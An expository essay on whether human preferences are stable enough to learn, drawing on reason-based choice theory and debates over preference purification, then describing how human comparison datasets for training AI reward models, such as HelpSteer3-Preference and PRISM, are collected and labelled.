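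*Constructive Alignment* (2026) divides preferences into layers, from short-term wants for comfort or pleasure up to abstract values, which it describes as relatively persistent. As independent evidence that values stay relatively stable across settings, it cites research in which people across many cultures organise their values around a few shared dimensions, such as security, achievement and benevolence. This research suggests that people's values have a common structure. But values this abstract are compatible with nearly any choice of snack, and two people who both put security first may still disagree about what to eat at a party.

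Even when a value explains someone's choices, something trivial may explain them equally well. Suppose that all the healthy snacks Nora has ever chosen at work came in green wrappers. Her choices could reflect a concern for health or a liking for green. *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) uses this pattern to test which of the two kinds of preference a language model generalises. Each option in its test cases combines a value with a surface preference. The paper's checks show that people can recognise the values in these options. Participants who were given the two combinations matched them to the right options in 98% of 210 trials. In another check, participants were given the value a user preferred and predicted what the user would choose. A system that learns from choices has to reason in the opposite direction, from the choice to the value. Nora's choices support both explanations equally until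 she is offered a healthy snack in a wrapper of another colour.

### The objection that any choices can be made consistent

An opponent of stable values can object that they could explain any choices, not just Nora's, because a fine enough description of the options makes any choices consistent. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, a later version of the paper that dealt with the polite guest, consider the extreme case, where a modeller may use a separate property for every option in every context. Every possible record of choices then has an explanation that fits it, but the explanation tells us only that the person chose cake in that context because they prefer cake in that context. Dietrich and List compare this to answering "I preferred one to the other" when asked why you chose teaching over banking.

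The same objection applies to theories that do without values, because anyone using them must also decide which options count as the same. An economist who says that Nora reversed her preference has already decided that cake at a party and cake at a desk are the same option. Infante and colleagues quote the economist Michael Bacharach, who held that sameness is never "unproblematically given" in decision theory. Joe, for example, may see himself as choosing between the cake at the front and the apple at the back. He is inconsistent only if we count the cake at the front and the cake at the back as one option.

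Dietrich and List reply that all scientific theories need auxiliary assumptions, and they give Mercury's orbit as an example. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that the orbit deviated from Newton's predictions. Some, including Urbain Le Verrier, proposed that an unseen planet, Vulcan, was pulling Mercury off course. This proposal was legitimate because astronomers could look for Vulcan. It saved Newton's theory for a while, but the contrary evidence kept growing, and Einstein's theory eventually replaced it.

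A description of Nora's options should likewise be testable on her other choices. "The other people here are eating it" may be true of cake at a party, fruit at a picnic or biscuits in a meeting, so we can check whether it affects her choice each time. "Cake at the party on 4 March" applies only once, so no later choice could show it to be wrong. The objection therefore rules out descriptions that fit only the choices they were meant to explain, but not the ones we can test.

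### One ranking over bundles of properties

Dietrich and List's model formalizes these ideas. A context, K, consists of the options on offer and anything else about the occasion that might matter, such as the time of day, background music or whether the chooser is drunk. Each option x has a set of properties in that context, P(x, K). Some of these properties may depend on what else is on offer, as they did for the polite guest.

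To explain someone's choices, the model needs two things:

- a function M that picks out, for each context, the properties that motivate the chooser there; and
- a ranking over bundles of properties, which is the same in every context.

In context K, the chooser sees option x as the bundle

x_K = P(x, K) ∩ M(K),

which contains the properties that x has and that also matter to the chooser in K. The chooser then takes the option whose bundle ranks highest. One constraint keeps M honest. If two contexts have all the same features, apart from the options themselves, the same properties must motivate the chooser in both. A modeller can't claim that Nora cared about her health on Monday and not on Tuesday without pointing to some difference between the days.

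The model allows two quite different accounts of Nora:

| | Her attention shifts | Her attention stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| What matters at the party | being a treat | being a treat, being healthy, joining in |
| What matters at the desk | being healthy | being a treat, being healthy, joining in |
| Fixed ranking | a treat above nothing; healthy above nothing | a treat that joins in, above healthy, above a treat alone |
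| Prediction for a birthday alone | cake | fruit |

In the left-hand account, a celebration makes Nora think of treats and an ordinary day makes her think of health. So at the party she notices only that the cake is a treat, and at the desk she notices only that the fruit is healthy. In the right-hand account, she considers the same three properties everywhere, but cake lets her join in only when others are eating it.

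Both accounts have a single fixed ranking and fit the two choices exactly, but they lead to different predictions for a birthday Nora spends alone. If any celebration turns her attention to treats, she will have cake. If she eats cake to join in, she will have fruit, because there is no one to join.

Some pairs of accounts predict the same choices in every context. Dietrich and List prove that any account with shifting attention has such a counterpart with constant attention. They illustrate this with Coco, who takes any piece of fruit from a basket until a chocolate-covered one appears. The smell makes him hungry, and he then takes the largest piece. We can say either that chocolate makes him start to care about size, or that he always considers both size and the presence of chocolate but prefers large fruit only when chocolate is there. We could not tell from any record of his choices which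 account is right. Dietrich and List concede that the constant version may be less plausible as psychology, since it requires him to keep more things in mind.

The model also gives an explicit condition under which explanations carry over to new contexts. Dietrich and List work out several rules for predicting choices in new contexts. The boldest applies only when a new context matches an old one in every feature that shifts the chooser's attention, and the bundles the chooser sees have also occurred together before. They prove that these predictions are accurate if the account that fits the old choices can be extended to the new contexts without adding more features that shift attention. A developer has to assume that Nora meets this condition, since the proof doesn't establish that she does.

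Two observations are very few by this standard. Unlike the desk, the party was a celebration and had other people present. If attention shifts and the modeller lists both features, either could be responsible, so the rule makes no prediction for a birthday spent alone. Dietrich and List recommend a large and representative mix of contexts, because we can't learn how luxury goods affect people's motives from a sample that contains none. A developer would learn less from a thousand more choices at the same party than from a few on other kinds of occasion.

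### Asking people what they want to want

Dietrich and List would accept evidence other than choices, such as what people report about their reasons. But they suggest that people may know which properties of the options they cared about without knowing what in the setting made them care. Nora could probably tell us that she wanted a treat, but she might not realise that the candles helped make her want one.

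Nora can also tell us what she thinks of her own wants. People have preferences about their preferences, as when a smoker wishes not to want cigarettes. In "Against Parsimony" (1985), the economist Albert Hirschman, drawing on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, used this idea to separate tastes from values. He calls a preference a taste if people don't argue about it, and a value once they begin to argue about it with others or themselves. If Nora likes apples more than pears, that is a taste. If she argues with herself about whether to keep eating cake at every party, a value is involved, and the argument may change what she does at the next one.

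People don't always want their preferences to be consistent. A discussion of *preference conditional on circumstances and past preference* on the forum LessWrong gives the example of someone who wants to be able to follow different tastes at different times. If Nora is like this, a system that correctly identified her favourite snack and served it everywhere would still frustrate something she cares about.

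Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, looks for values before a person has any options to rank. In his example, someone choosing between two jokes to tell colleagues has already made a larger choice, to spend their attention looking for jokes rather than, say, ways to be precise. He calls this an attentional policy. Since attention is limited, each policy crowds out others, so the policies people adopt reveal what they put first.

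Only some of these policies count as values. A driver watches the road to avoid a crash and would gladly let a machine do it. Someone who has decided to be honest with friends may also notice benefits, such as closer friendships and useful advice, but comes to see honesty as part of a good friendship. Edelman reserves the word "values" for policies like the second and proposes interview questions to identify them. The questions cover whether the person gives a few reasons that all point to one result or many scattered ones, whether they would be relieved if a clone could take over the task, and whether they keep checking that it is working while they do it.

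Suppose Nora looks out for healthy food at work, and a pill could give her every benefit of eating fruit. If she would happily take the pill and stop thinking about food, her attention to health is a means to an end, not a value in Edelman's sense. A system that had learned to value fruit for its own sake would keep ordering it after she started taking the pill. Suppose she also looks for ways to join in at parties. If she would hate to send a clone to celebrate in her place, joining in is one of her values.

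The same questions can distinguish people who make the same choice for different reasons. Edelman imagines Janet, who takes a miserable job and says she is taking responsibility for her family. If she considered many ways of being responsible and settled on this one, the choice expresses her values. If she was searching for any job that would feed her children, it mostly reflects her situation. Edelman would count only the first kind of choice when measuring what benefits people.

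Values as Edelman describes them vary more across settings than the argument from generalisation seems to assume. A person who values being vulnerable with friends knows that this doesn't apply when giving directions to a stranger. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) also describes values as highly contextual, and says that people can learn better ones. It defines one value as wiser than another for a given context if a person who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second, for instance because the first clarifies what was important about the second. If this is right, a developer has to learn what a person values and in which contexts, and be ready for both to change.

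There is little evidence for Edelman's test. He writes that the signs of a value almost always occur together, but gives no figures. He also concedes that the interviews demand more introspection and eloquence than a simple choice, that their results are harder to verify, and that he isn't proposing to run them on the scale of a recommender system. A rater's written justification might tell a developer what the rater noticed about an answer, but someone would have to ask the rater whether they would still care once a machine could take over the task.

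## The doubt that any fixed ranking lies underneath

Edelman uses interviews to ask people directly about the reasons for their choices. Behavioural economists, who study how real decisions depart from the textbook model, usually start from the choices themselves. They identify the errors that affected a choice, work out what the person would have chosen without them, and treat the result as what the person really prefers. Hausman calls this preference purification. It is meant to recover a stable ranking even when a person's choices conflict, which is what a developer with conflicting comparison labels would want, but critics doubt that any such ranking underlies the choices.

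### The cafeteria director's problem

Joe's cafeteria was originally an example about its director, who has to put some food at the front of the counter. In 2003 Sunstein and Thaler argued that she can't simply give customers what they would choose on their own, because their choices depend on how she displays the food. They said she should arrange it in whatever way she thinks will make customers best off. Sugden (2015) points out in *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent* that their book *Nudge* (2008) revised this aim to making customers better off "as judged by themselves".

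But Joe takes cake when the cake is in front and fruit when the fruit is, so it is unclear what his own judgement is. Sunstein and Thaler call a decision bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. By that standard, the director should imagine what Joe would take if he had all of these, and serve him that.

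This lets the director say that she is helping Joe rather than overruling him. Infante and colleagues contrast her with a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The child wants the chocolate and enjoys it, so the parent can't claim to be correcting a mistake. The director can make that claim, but only if the perfected Joe would take the same snack wherever it stood in the display. Infante and colleagues find that Sunstein and Thaler assume this consistency without arguing for it.

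Other economists purify preferences with a formula. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker (2001) consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about risky treatments, but the answers conflict. The doctor fits a model that allows for two common biases, giving probabilities the wrong weight and minding losses more than equal gains. She then sets both biases to zero and uses the corrected model to choose. A developer could likewise model raters' errors in comparison labels and then remove them.

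### Which of two answers is the mistake?

The difficulty shows up in an experiment with coffee mugs that Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler published in 1990. The researchers asked one group of students to choose between a mug and various sums of money. They gave a mug to each student in another group and asked which of those sums they would sell it for. Both groups faced the same outcomes, a mug or some money, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers.

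Psychologists can explain the gap. The sellers were thinking about losing a mug and the choosers about gaining one, and losses attract more attention. It is hard to see how this could be a good reason to value a mug at more than twice as much. But as Infante and colleagues observe, that doesn't tell us whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. Someone who wanted to purify these valuations would have to decide which group had made the error, and the experiment gives no basis for deciding. (As in the snack experiment, each group consisted of different people.)

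Sometimes people do correct themselves. The statistician Leonard Savage considered two choices between gambles, devised by the economist Maurice Allais. In the first, he preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, he preferred a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. Many people share both preferences, but together they violate expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, which Savage himself had helped to develop. He then rewrote the gambles as a lottery with a hundred tickets:

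| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, option A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| First choice, option B | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Second choice, option A | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Second choice, option B | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

In each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option Savage takes, so he ignored them. The two choices are identical on the remaining eleven tickets. He asked himself whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for a ten-in-eleven chance of $2,500,000, decided he would not, and concluded that he had been wrong about the second choice.

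Savage seems to have successfully purified his own preferences. Infante and colleagues reply that he had only added a third preference to the two that conflicted, and then let it decide because he felt surer of it. They see nothing wrong with that, but another person might reflect just as carefully, feel surer of something else and correct the other choice. Savage's reflections gave him consistent preferences he could accept, but didn't show that he had held them all along.

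### The rational agent inside

Infante and colleagues conclude that purification treats a person as if a perfectly rational agent were living inside a faulty psychological shell. The shell's faults are poor information, errors in calculation and failures to carry out the agent's decisions. Purification tries to recover what the agent would have done without these faults. No behavioural economist literally believes in this agent, but Infante and colleagues argue that the method assumes everyone can, by reasoning without error, arrive at preferences that don't change with the context.

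The first objection is that nobody has explained, in psychological terms, how the inner agent could choose consistently. Behavioural economics began with the finding that ordinary mental processes don't reliably produce consistent choices, so consistent choices need explaining as much as inconsistent ones do. One candidate for the inner agent is what psychologists call System 2, which is slow and reflective, while System 1 is fast and automatic. But System 2 probably evolved later, to help when System 1 has difficulty, and there is no obvious reason why it should be able to rank everything unaided.

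Sugden adds that psychologists can explain context-dependent choices without mentioning true preferences. A hungry person choosing between an apple and a Mars bar pays more attention to energy and less to health, and so is more likely to take the Mars bar. Calling one way of distributing attention correct and the others distorted adds nothing to this explanation.

It might still help the cafeteria director if she could say which distribution of attention is correct. But even equal attention favours different foods depending on how we divide up the considerations. Sugden asks whether health and slimness count as one consideration or two. Suppose cake scores 5 for enjoyment and nothing for health, while fruit scores 1 for enjoyment and 3 for health. Cake wins by 5 to 4. If we count slimness separately, and fruit scores another 3 for it and cake nothing, fruit wins by 7 to 5.

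A similar problem arises with units. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2013) model shoppers who pay too much attention to whichever feature stands out. A shopper without this bias values a bottle of wine at its quality minus its price. They imagine a French wine at $20 and an Austrian wine at $10, with the French wine perhaps 50% better. Sugden suggests that a shopper might rate the wines 9 and 6 out of 10. Subtracting the prices gives −11 for the French wine and −4 for the Austrian, so the unbiased shopper buys the Austrian. If the shopper rates the same wines 90 and 60 out of 100, the results are 70 and 50, and the shopper buys the French. Bordalo and colleagues avoid this by measuring quality in dollars, but then the shopper must already know how many dollars the better taste is worth, which is what they were trying to decide.

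### A perfect reasoner at the counter

For the sake of argument, Infante and colleagues grant the inner agent all its powers. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, the memory of an IBM supercomputer and Gandhi's self-control, and knows everything ever published. He is otherwise identical to Joe, with the same feelings and inclinations. Would the position of the cake affect what he takes?

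Hausman would say that an item's place on the counter can't affect SuperReasoner's preferences. He defines a preference as a judgement about which option is better, taking into account everything the person thinks relevant. SuperReasoner knows that an item's place doesn't make it better, so his judgement of whether cake is better than fruit can't depend on which is in front.

A perfect reasoner may be unable to judge either the cake or the fruit better overall, even though he knows exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. To rank them, he must also know how to weigh health against enjoyment, and Infante and colleagues know of no argument that reasoning must produce an answer. If it doesn't, he still feels the same pull as Joe towards whichever is in front. Following that pull breaks no principle of reasoning, so he could choose cake one day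 and fruit the next only because their positions had changed.

Insisting that a rational person must rank every pair of options doesn't help the director. SuperReasoner would then have to invent a ranking where his reasons ran out, and an invented ranking wouldn't show what Joe prefers. This is the most damaging of the arguments because it applies even if we can identify and remove every error of reasoning.

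### Regret, and preferences made to order

Hausman replied that purification needs no inner agent, and that we sometimes know enough about a person to say which choice was the mistake. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, discuss the two ways he proposed for identifying the mistake.

Designing an experiment that presents the options without bias is harder than it sounds. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that people's rankings of bets depend on how they are asked. Suppose one bet gives a 90% chance of $10 and another a 10% chance of $90. Many people choose the likelier win when offered both, but put a higher price on the long shot when asked to value each bet separately. Psychologists call this a preference reversal. A common explanation is that people setting a price start from the size of the prize, since both are in dollars,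 and don't reduce it enough for the poor odds. Neither question is obviously biased, so we can't discard either answer for that reason. A developer has the same problem when raters could be asked either to pick the better of two answers or to score each one separately.

Slovic concluded in "The Construction of Preference" (1995) that people often construct a preference when asked for it, from whatever considerations are salient at that moment. If so, asking Joe whether he prefers cake may lead him to form a preference rather than report an existing one, and the preference he forms will depend partly on how he is asked.

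Hausman's other proposal relies on what else we know about Joe. If he generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, we can say that health matters more to him than sweets, and that he would prefer the fruit if he were thinking clearly. Joe can confirm or dispute this account.

Infante and colleagues respond by adding detail to the story. Joe cares about his health and appearance, but he also thinks that small pleasures matter and that people can follow their resolutions too strictly. In the cafeteria, with the cake in front of him, he weighs all this and chooses the cake. Later, no longer hungry, he sees his waistline in the mirror and regrets his choice. But if he hadn't brought enough money for the cake, he might have regretted having to eat the fruit. As with Nora's regrets, we would need a reason to trust one judgment over the other. Asking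 Joe which situation brings out his true self doesn't settle it either, since his answer may also depend on where he is when we ask.

Joe cares about health, appearance and pleasure in both places, but how much of one he would give up for another changes. A developer could therefore learn a stable and accurate list of the things Joe values and still be unable to say whether he should have cake. Nora's choices made sense because her weights stayed fixed while the party changed what the cake could offer her, whereas Joe's weights change even though the cake is the same.

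Hausman's argument remains persuasive for people less evenly divided than this Joe. Someone who regrets every cake they eat, plans to avoid cake, and says so even with one in front of them has given the same verdict in many settings. The critics show that we can't assume such agreement, but we may still find it in some people.

### A tidier version of the same person

Lukas Beck, whose criticism of revealed preference theory appeared above, has since tried to define purified preferences without an inner agent. He asks what a person's attitudes would be if they were changed just enough to be consistent. Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes he must choose fruit to do so, knows he is free to choose it, and still intends to take cake. Replacing his intention to take cake with an intention to take fruit removes the conflict, and we can call the resulting preferences purified. Beck compares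 Joe's attitudes with one another, regardless of how they arose, and makes no claim about what goes on in his head.

This answers the complaint about missing psychology, but we could also remove the conflict by dropping Joe's intention to stay healthy, which is also a single change and makes cake the purified choice. Beck replies that dropping this intention would probably cause conflicts elsewhere, because much of what Joe does depends on it. If two repairs are equally small, he would break the tie using general knowledge about what is good for people, such as the fact that health usually is. He doesn't think this knowledge should override someone whose attitudes don't conflict and who consistently prefers cake.

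However, when Joe's own attitudes don't favour either snack, the tie-breaker settles the choice by a general opinion about health, so the director can no longer say that Joe is better off by his own judgement.

Johanna Thoma, who defended revealed preference against some of its critics, raises this point against purification as a whole. In *The precision fallacy* (2026), she grants for the sake of argument that people ought to have complete and consistent preferences, but denies that this implies there is a particular set of preferences they ought to have. For example, parents may be obliged to name their baby by Friday without being obliged to choose any particular name. Until an undecided person decides, there may be no fact about which option serves their interests better.

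One of her examples concerns three flats:

| | Size | Commute | Distance from nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat C | small | medium | close |
| Flat D | medium | short | far |
| Flat E | large | long | medium |

Someone who compares the flats two at a time might prefer D to C because it is bigger and has a shorter commute, E to D because it is bigger and closer to nature, and C to E because it has a shorter commute and is closer to nature. Each preference is based on two of the three advantages, but the preferences form a circle. To be consistent, this person must change at least one of them. Consistency doesn't determine which one, and their wishes for space, a short commute and nature may not determine it either.

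Thoma sees two honest responses. One is to accept a ranking with gaps, as Bernheim and Rangel do when they leave cake and fruit unranked. The other is to fill the gaps with an objective standard of what is good for people, and to admit that this measures something other than people's own judgement.

Infante and colleagues suggest a more practical compromise, which they call regularisation. An economist who maps unemployment needs one address for each job seeker, though some people have two homes and others none. The economist assigns addresses by a somewhat arbitrary rule, without claiming to know where anyone truly lives. The doctor with the unconscious patient could likewise build a consistent model from inconsistent answers without claiming that it was in the patient's mind. A developer could defend a reward model that gives every answer one score in the same way, but would then have to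 justify the rule used to settle conflicts between labels, and couldn't do so by saying "this is what people really want".

### When the setting is informative

The argument so far has assumed that the position of the cake is irrelevant. *Permissible preference purification* (2024) suggests checking this case by case. It accepts that some true preferences may depend on context, but denies that economists should therefore give up on true preferences. It argues that they should establish the source of each context effect, because the source determines whether they may correct the choice.

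The psychologists Shlomi Sher, Craig McKenzie and colleagues argue that people often respond to context because it gives them information. For example, people rate a treatment more highly if a doctor says that 80% of patients survive than if the doctor says that 20% die. The two descriptions are logically equivalent, but speakers tend to mention whichever rate is higher than usual, and to describe things they favour in positive terms. So a patient who hears about survival can sensibly infer that the treatment is better than most.

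Sher and McKenzie tested this idea on a well-known inconsistency. Participants set salaries for two job applicants. One had better grades but had written only 10 programs in an unfamiliar programming language, and the other had written 70. Participants who saw both applicants offered more to the one with 70 programs, but when each participant saw only one, the applicant with 10 programs got higher offers. This reversal could be rational, because participants had little way of knowing whether 10 programs was a lot. When the researchers asked what was typical, the answers differed greatly depending on which applicants participants had seen. The researchers then gave these estimates to new participants, who each judged one applicant, and the same reversal appeared. The different beliefs about what was typical were enough to produce it, even if people valued experience the same amount throughout.

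In such cases people still have a stable value. Participants wanted an applicant with more experience than usual, and the context changed their beliefs about what was usual. A modeller who recorded those beliefs could explain both sets of salaries with one preference. Purification is also harder to justify here, because removing the influence of the context would remove something people had correctly learned from the context.

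Joe might be drawing a similar inference, taking the front position as a sign of what is fresh or what the cafeteria recommends. We could test this by telling him that the director tossed a coin to decide the display. If he then chooses the same snack wherever it stands, he was responding to a hint, and the remedy is to give him accurate information. If he keeps taking whatever is in front, we could ask whether he had noticed the other snack. If he says "I didn't see the fruit" and swaps his cake for it, he made an ordinary mistake, which he would thank the director for preventing. If he saw both snacks, knew about the coin and still follows the display, he may have no settled preference for her to discover.

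Sher, McKenzie and colleagues don't claim that every context effect is sensible. Information doesn't explain why the Amsterdam workers ordered differently in the late afternoon, or why Joe, in the mirror example, weighs the facts differently in the two places even though he has all of them in both.

Some economists would accept such differences. *The view from manywhere* favours a standard of welfare whose results may depend on context. This standard is intermediate between two simpler ones that the paper rejects, the judgement a person happens to make now and an "enlightened" judgement that would be the same in every context. An AI system using this standard would learn what Joe wants in the cafeteria and what he wants at the mirror, without assuming that one of them must be wrong. It would still have to decide how to respond when he asks at the mirror for a rule about what to order in the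 cafeteria.

### Answering to a role

An assistant in that position could look to its role for guidance. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that these preferences can conflict across contexts. Some values may have no common scale, as with health and pleasure for SuperReasoner. Zhi-Xuan et al. also deny that rationality requires the complete ranking that expected utility theory assumes. They conclude that an AI system should meet standards appropriate to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards.

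Suppose an assistant orders Joe's food. On the purification view, it must discover whether he really prefers fruit. On the role view, it needs to know what a good assistant does for a client whose preferences conflict. It might follow a standing instruction until Joe cancels it, remind him of a resolution if he has asked for reminders, and refuse payment from a bakery to favour cake. The assistant can follow these rules both in the cafeteria and at the mirror, even though Joe's preferences differ between the two.

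So the proposal still relies on stable values, but it looks for them in shared expectations about how an assistant should behave instead of in one person's ranking of snacks. Those expectations must rest on something people care about across settings, such as honesty or control over their own lives, or the agreement wouldn't last. But a norm can be stable in a way that a ranking in Joe's head may not be, because people can write it down, argue about it and bind themselves to it. It also need not have existed before they agreed to it. In this respect a role norm resembles regularisation with the consent of those affected.

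A defender of individual preferences would object that this begs the question, because a good assistant's first duty is to do what its client wants. If Joe has no stable preference, the norm "do what Joe wants" doesn't settle what the assistant should do. Asking him doesn't settle it either, because his answer may depend on whether he is asked before or after lunch, and someone must choose when to ask. Role norms help only where they add something to Joe's wishes, such as a rule about which of his instructions takes priority.

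A more serious objection is that negotiated standards let a group decide matters that purification, for all its faults, tries to settle by the preferences of the person whose life it is. A group might agree that food assistants should steer people towards fruit, and Joe could then be denied cake by a majority that has never met him. Zhi-Xuan and her co-authors could reply that a sensible agreement would leave such matters to each user, and that they want AI systems to serve many different ends. That seems right, but the outcome would then depend on who takes part and how strongly they care about leaving people alone. The negotiators' own preferences may also vary with the wording of the proposals, just as the students' valuations varied with the offer of a mug.

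Sugden, who would protect Joe in another way, has argued for judging economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people, whether or not their choices reveal a consistent preference. Infante and colleagues note that people who know their choices depend on context might still want others to respect those choices. Joe may know that he takes whatever is in front of him and still not want anyone to decide for him. This is a good reason to let Joe choose when he can, but it does little to help an assistant that must order before he arrives.

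The role view also changes what developers should ask of raters. A rater can pick the answer they prefer or the one a good assistant would give, and the comparison label looks the same either way. If the developer wants the good assistant's answer, a rater's passing taste for rhyme or brevity is irrelevant, and disagreements between raters are partly about the standard. The developer can respond to those disagreements by clarifying the instructions, without first finding out what each rater prefers.

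## How comparison datasets are collected

How raters understand their task depends on how the developer sets it up, from the wording of the instructions to the buttons on the screen. Most developers keep these details private, but Wang and colleagues published theirs for HelpSteer3-Preference, so we can follow that dataset from the contract to the training file and compare it with other designs. HelpSteer3-Preference is the third in a series from NVIDIA, after HelpSteer (2023) and HelpSteer2-Preference (2024), which had 9,125 comparisons.

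### The contract

The data company Scale AI supplied NVIDIA's raters for the English conversations, and another company, Translated, supplied them for conversations in 13 other languages. Lambert describes how such contracts usually work. A smaller contract costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with a new batch of labels each week. The developer and the vendor agree on instructions first, then refine them during the early batches, many of which are discarded. Vendors schedule their workers weeks or months ahead, so a developer can't easily postpone collection until its model is ready.

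Buying labels in one short window and training on them later makes sense only if preferences stay stable. Lambert doubts that they always do, and says raters' preferences may shift while they work through a long series of examples.

### Other people's questions

Wang and colleagues took their prompts from real conversations with chatbots. For general and scientific topics, they used WildChat-1M, a collection of a million conversations. For programming and for languages other than English, they used ShareGPT, about 90,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had volunteered. They sampled across topics, languages and levels of difficulty.

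They also told raters to skip many prompts, including requests for medical, legal or financial advice, questions about the assistant itself, and anything that required knowing about events after July 2024. One of their examples is a person asking what to do about feeling depressed or suicidal. A reward model trained on this dataset alone would still score any answer to that question, but the score would rest on the assumption that what people want from an answer about spreadsheets or holiday plans carries over to a crisis.

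Raters also have to guess what someone wanted when they judge answers to that person's question. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from customers who were trying out an early version of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website. They asked raters to infer each customer's intention and to skip prompts that were too unclear. They acknowledge that a rater's guess may differ from what the customer meant.

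The AI company Anthropic avoided this problem in its early work on the Claude models. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), raters wrote their own messages. At each turn the rater saw two replies and picked one, and the conversation continued from there. These raters knew what they had meant to ask, but they were asking because they were paid to.

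### Two answers to compare

For each prompt, Wang and colleagues generated answers with two different models from a pool of 17. The models ranged from 2 billion to several hundred billion parameters.

Wang and colleagues didn't want any of ChatGPT's text in the dataset, so for longer conversations they kept the users' messages and had their own models rewrite the assistant's earlier turns. A rater may therefore read a user's reaction to an answer that the user never saw. After reading about a hundred of these conversations, Wang and colleagues judged that unnatural ones were too rare to be a major concern.

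A choice shows only how someone ranks the answers they were shown, which here are whatever two models wrote. Lambert reports that labels work best when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one, because each family of models has its own writing style. A developer who trains a different model on HelpSteer3-Preference has to assume that judgments of answers from the dataset's 17 models also apply to answers written in another style.

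### Choosing the raters

More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions rated answers for HelpSteer3-Preference. Raters needed a relevant degree to judge scientific answers and experience as software engineers to judge code. These requirements changed which countries the raters were in. Of the general raters, 57% were in the United States and 17% in Britain, while 25% of the programmers were in the United States, 20% in India and 15% in Egypt.

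Ouyang and colleagues selected their raters with a test. Candidates ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own, aiming for roughly 75% agreement. This treats the researchers' ranking as correct, so a candidate with firm but unusual tastes does badly. That is sensible when hiring people to apply a standard, but it is a poor way to find out what people prefer. The test also doesn't seem to have made the raters more alike. Those who passed it agreed with one another about 73% of the time, while a second group who hadn't taken it agreed about 77% of the time.

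Bai and colleagues selected people for their writing instead. They guessed that raters who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also be good judges, and they let these raters decide for themselves what counted as helpful. When they later compared the raters' choices with those of Anthropic's researchers, the two agreed only about 63% of the time. (Two people tossing coins would agree 50% of the time.)

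PRISM is a dataset designed to study disagreement. To build it, Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 English speakers from many countries, including samples that match the census in Britain and the United States. They concentrated on controversial and value-laden topics, and linked every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. Researchers can therefore see who preferred an answer and whether that person's other ratings are consistent with that preference, whereas most other datasets show only which answer won.

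### What raters are told to prefer

Raters for HelpSteer3-Preference first scored each of two answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, correctness, clarity, complexity and length, and explained the helpfulness score in writing. They then compared the two answers, giving priority to overall helpfulness, then correctness, then clarity. They were to consider length and complexity only when everything else was equal.

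The instructions also settle particular cases. Suppose a user asks who won the 2024 European football championship. One answer correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong. The other gets the date and city right but names England. Wang and colleagues tell raters to prefer the first answer, although it contains more mistakes, because the user mainly wanted to know the winner. Most people would probably agree, but a rater who didn't would still have to choose that answer.

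There is some evidence that such rules affect the finished model. Wang and colleagues asked the programmers to consider whether code had enough comments and followed an established style, as well as whether it worked. They then trained a reward model on the programming comparisons alone. It did poorly on two tests that scored code only on correctness, and they suspect that the attention to style was part of the reason. InstructGPT sometimes hedged when a question had an obvious answer, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had told raters to reward answers that admit uncertainty.

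The same rater can give opposite labels under different instructions. OpenAI told raters to prioritize helpfulness to the user when labeling InstructGPT's training data, but to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. If a helpful answer contained a false claim and a duller answer didn't, a conscientious rater might choose the helpful one when labeling training data and the duller one in the final evaluation.

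Without instructions, however, raters who disagree may be answering different questions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. A developer could fix that with a clearer definition. But if raters understand the question in the same way and still want different things, a definition would only hide the difference. PRISM's designers gave participants no guidelines on what makes an answer good, accepting the risk of different interpretations to avoid hiding differences in what people want.

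### Grades and ties

HelpSteer3 raters can say that either answer is slightly better, better or much better than the other, or that neither is valid, but they can't choose a tie. According to Lambert, Anthropic's raters used an eight-grade scale, also without a tie. An even number of grades forces every rater to take a side, so the data can't show that a rater was indifferent.

Raters have to choose an answer even when they consider two answers tied. Wang and colleagues tell them to slightly prefer the shorter one in that case. The resulting label looks like a mild preference for that answer, but it reflects the developer's rule, and the opposite rule would have produced the opposite label from the same rater.

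InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine answers at once, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs. OpenAI encouraged them to give answers of similar quality the same rank, but dropped the tied pairs before training the reward model. The Bradley–Terry formula can represent indifference as two equal scores, but dropping the ties removes the most direct evidence for equal scores.

On Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two chatbots and vote for the better reply or declare a tie.

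Grades of preference strength may also not be comparable between groups of raters. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the overall verdicts on English conversations cluster around "better", while those on conversations in other languages cluster around the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suggest that the prompts in other languages may have been easier, so the two answers differed less, or that Scale AI may have trained its raters, perhaps unintentionally, to give stronger verdicts than Translated's raters did. If the second explanation is right, a "better" from one company may mean the same as a "slightly better" from the other, and the grades reflect the raters' training as well as the strength of their preferences.

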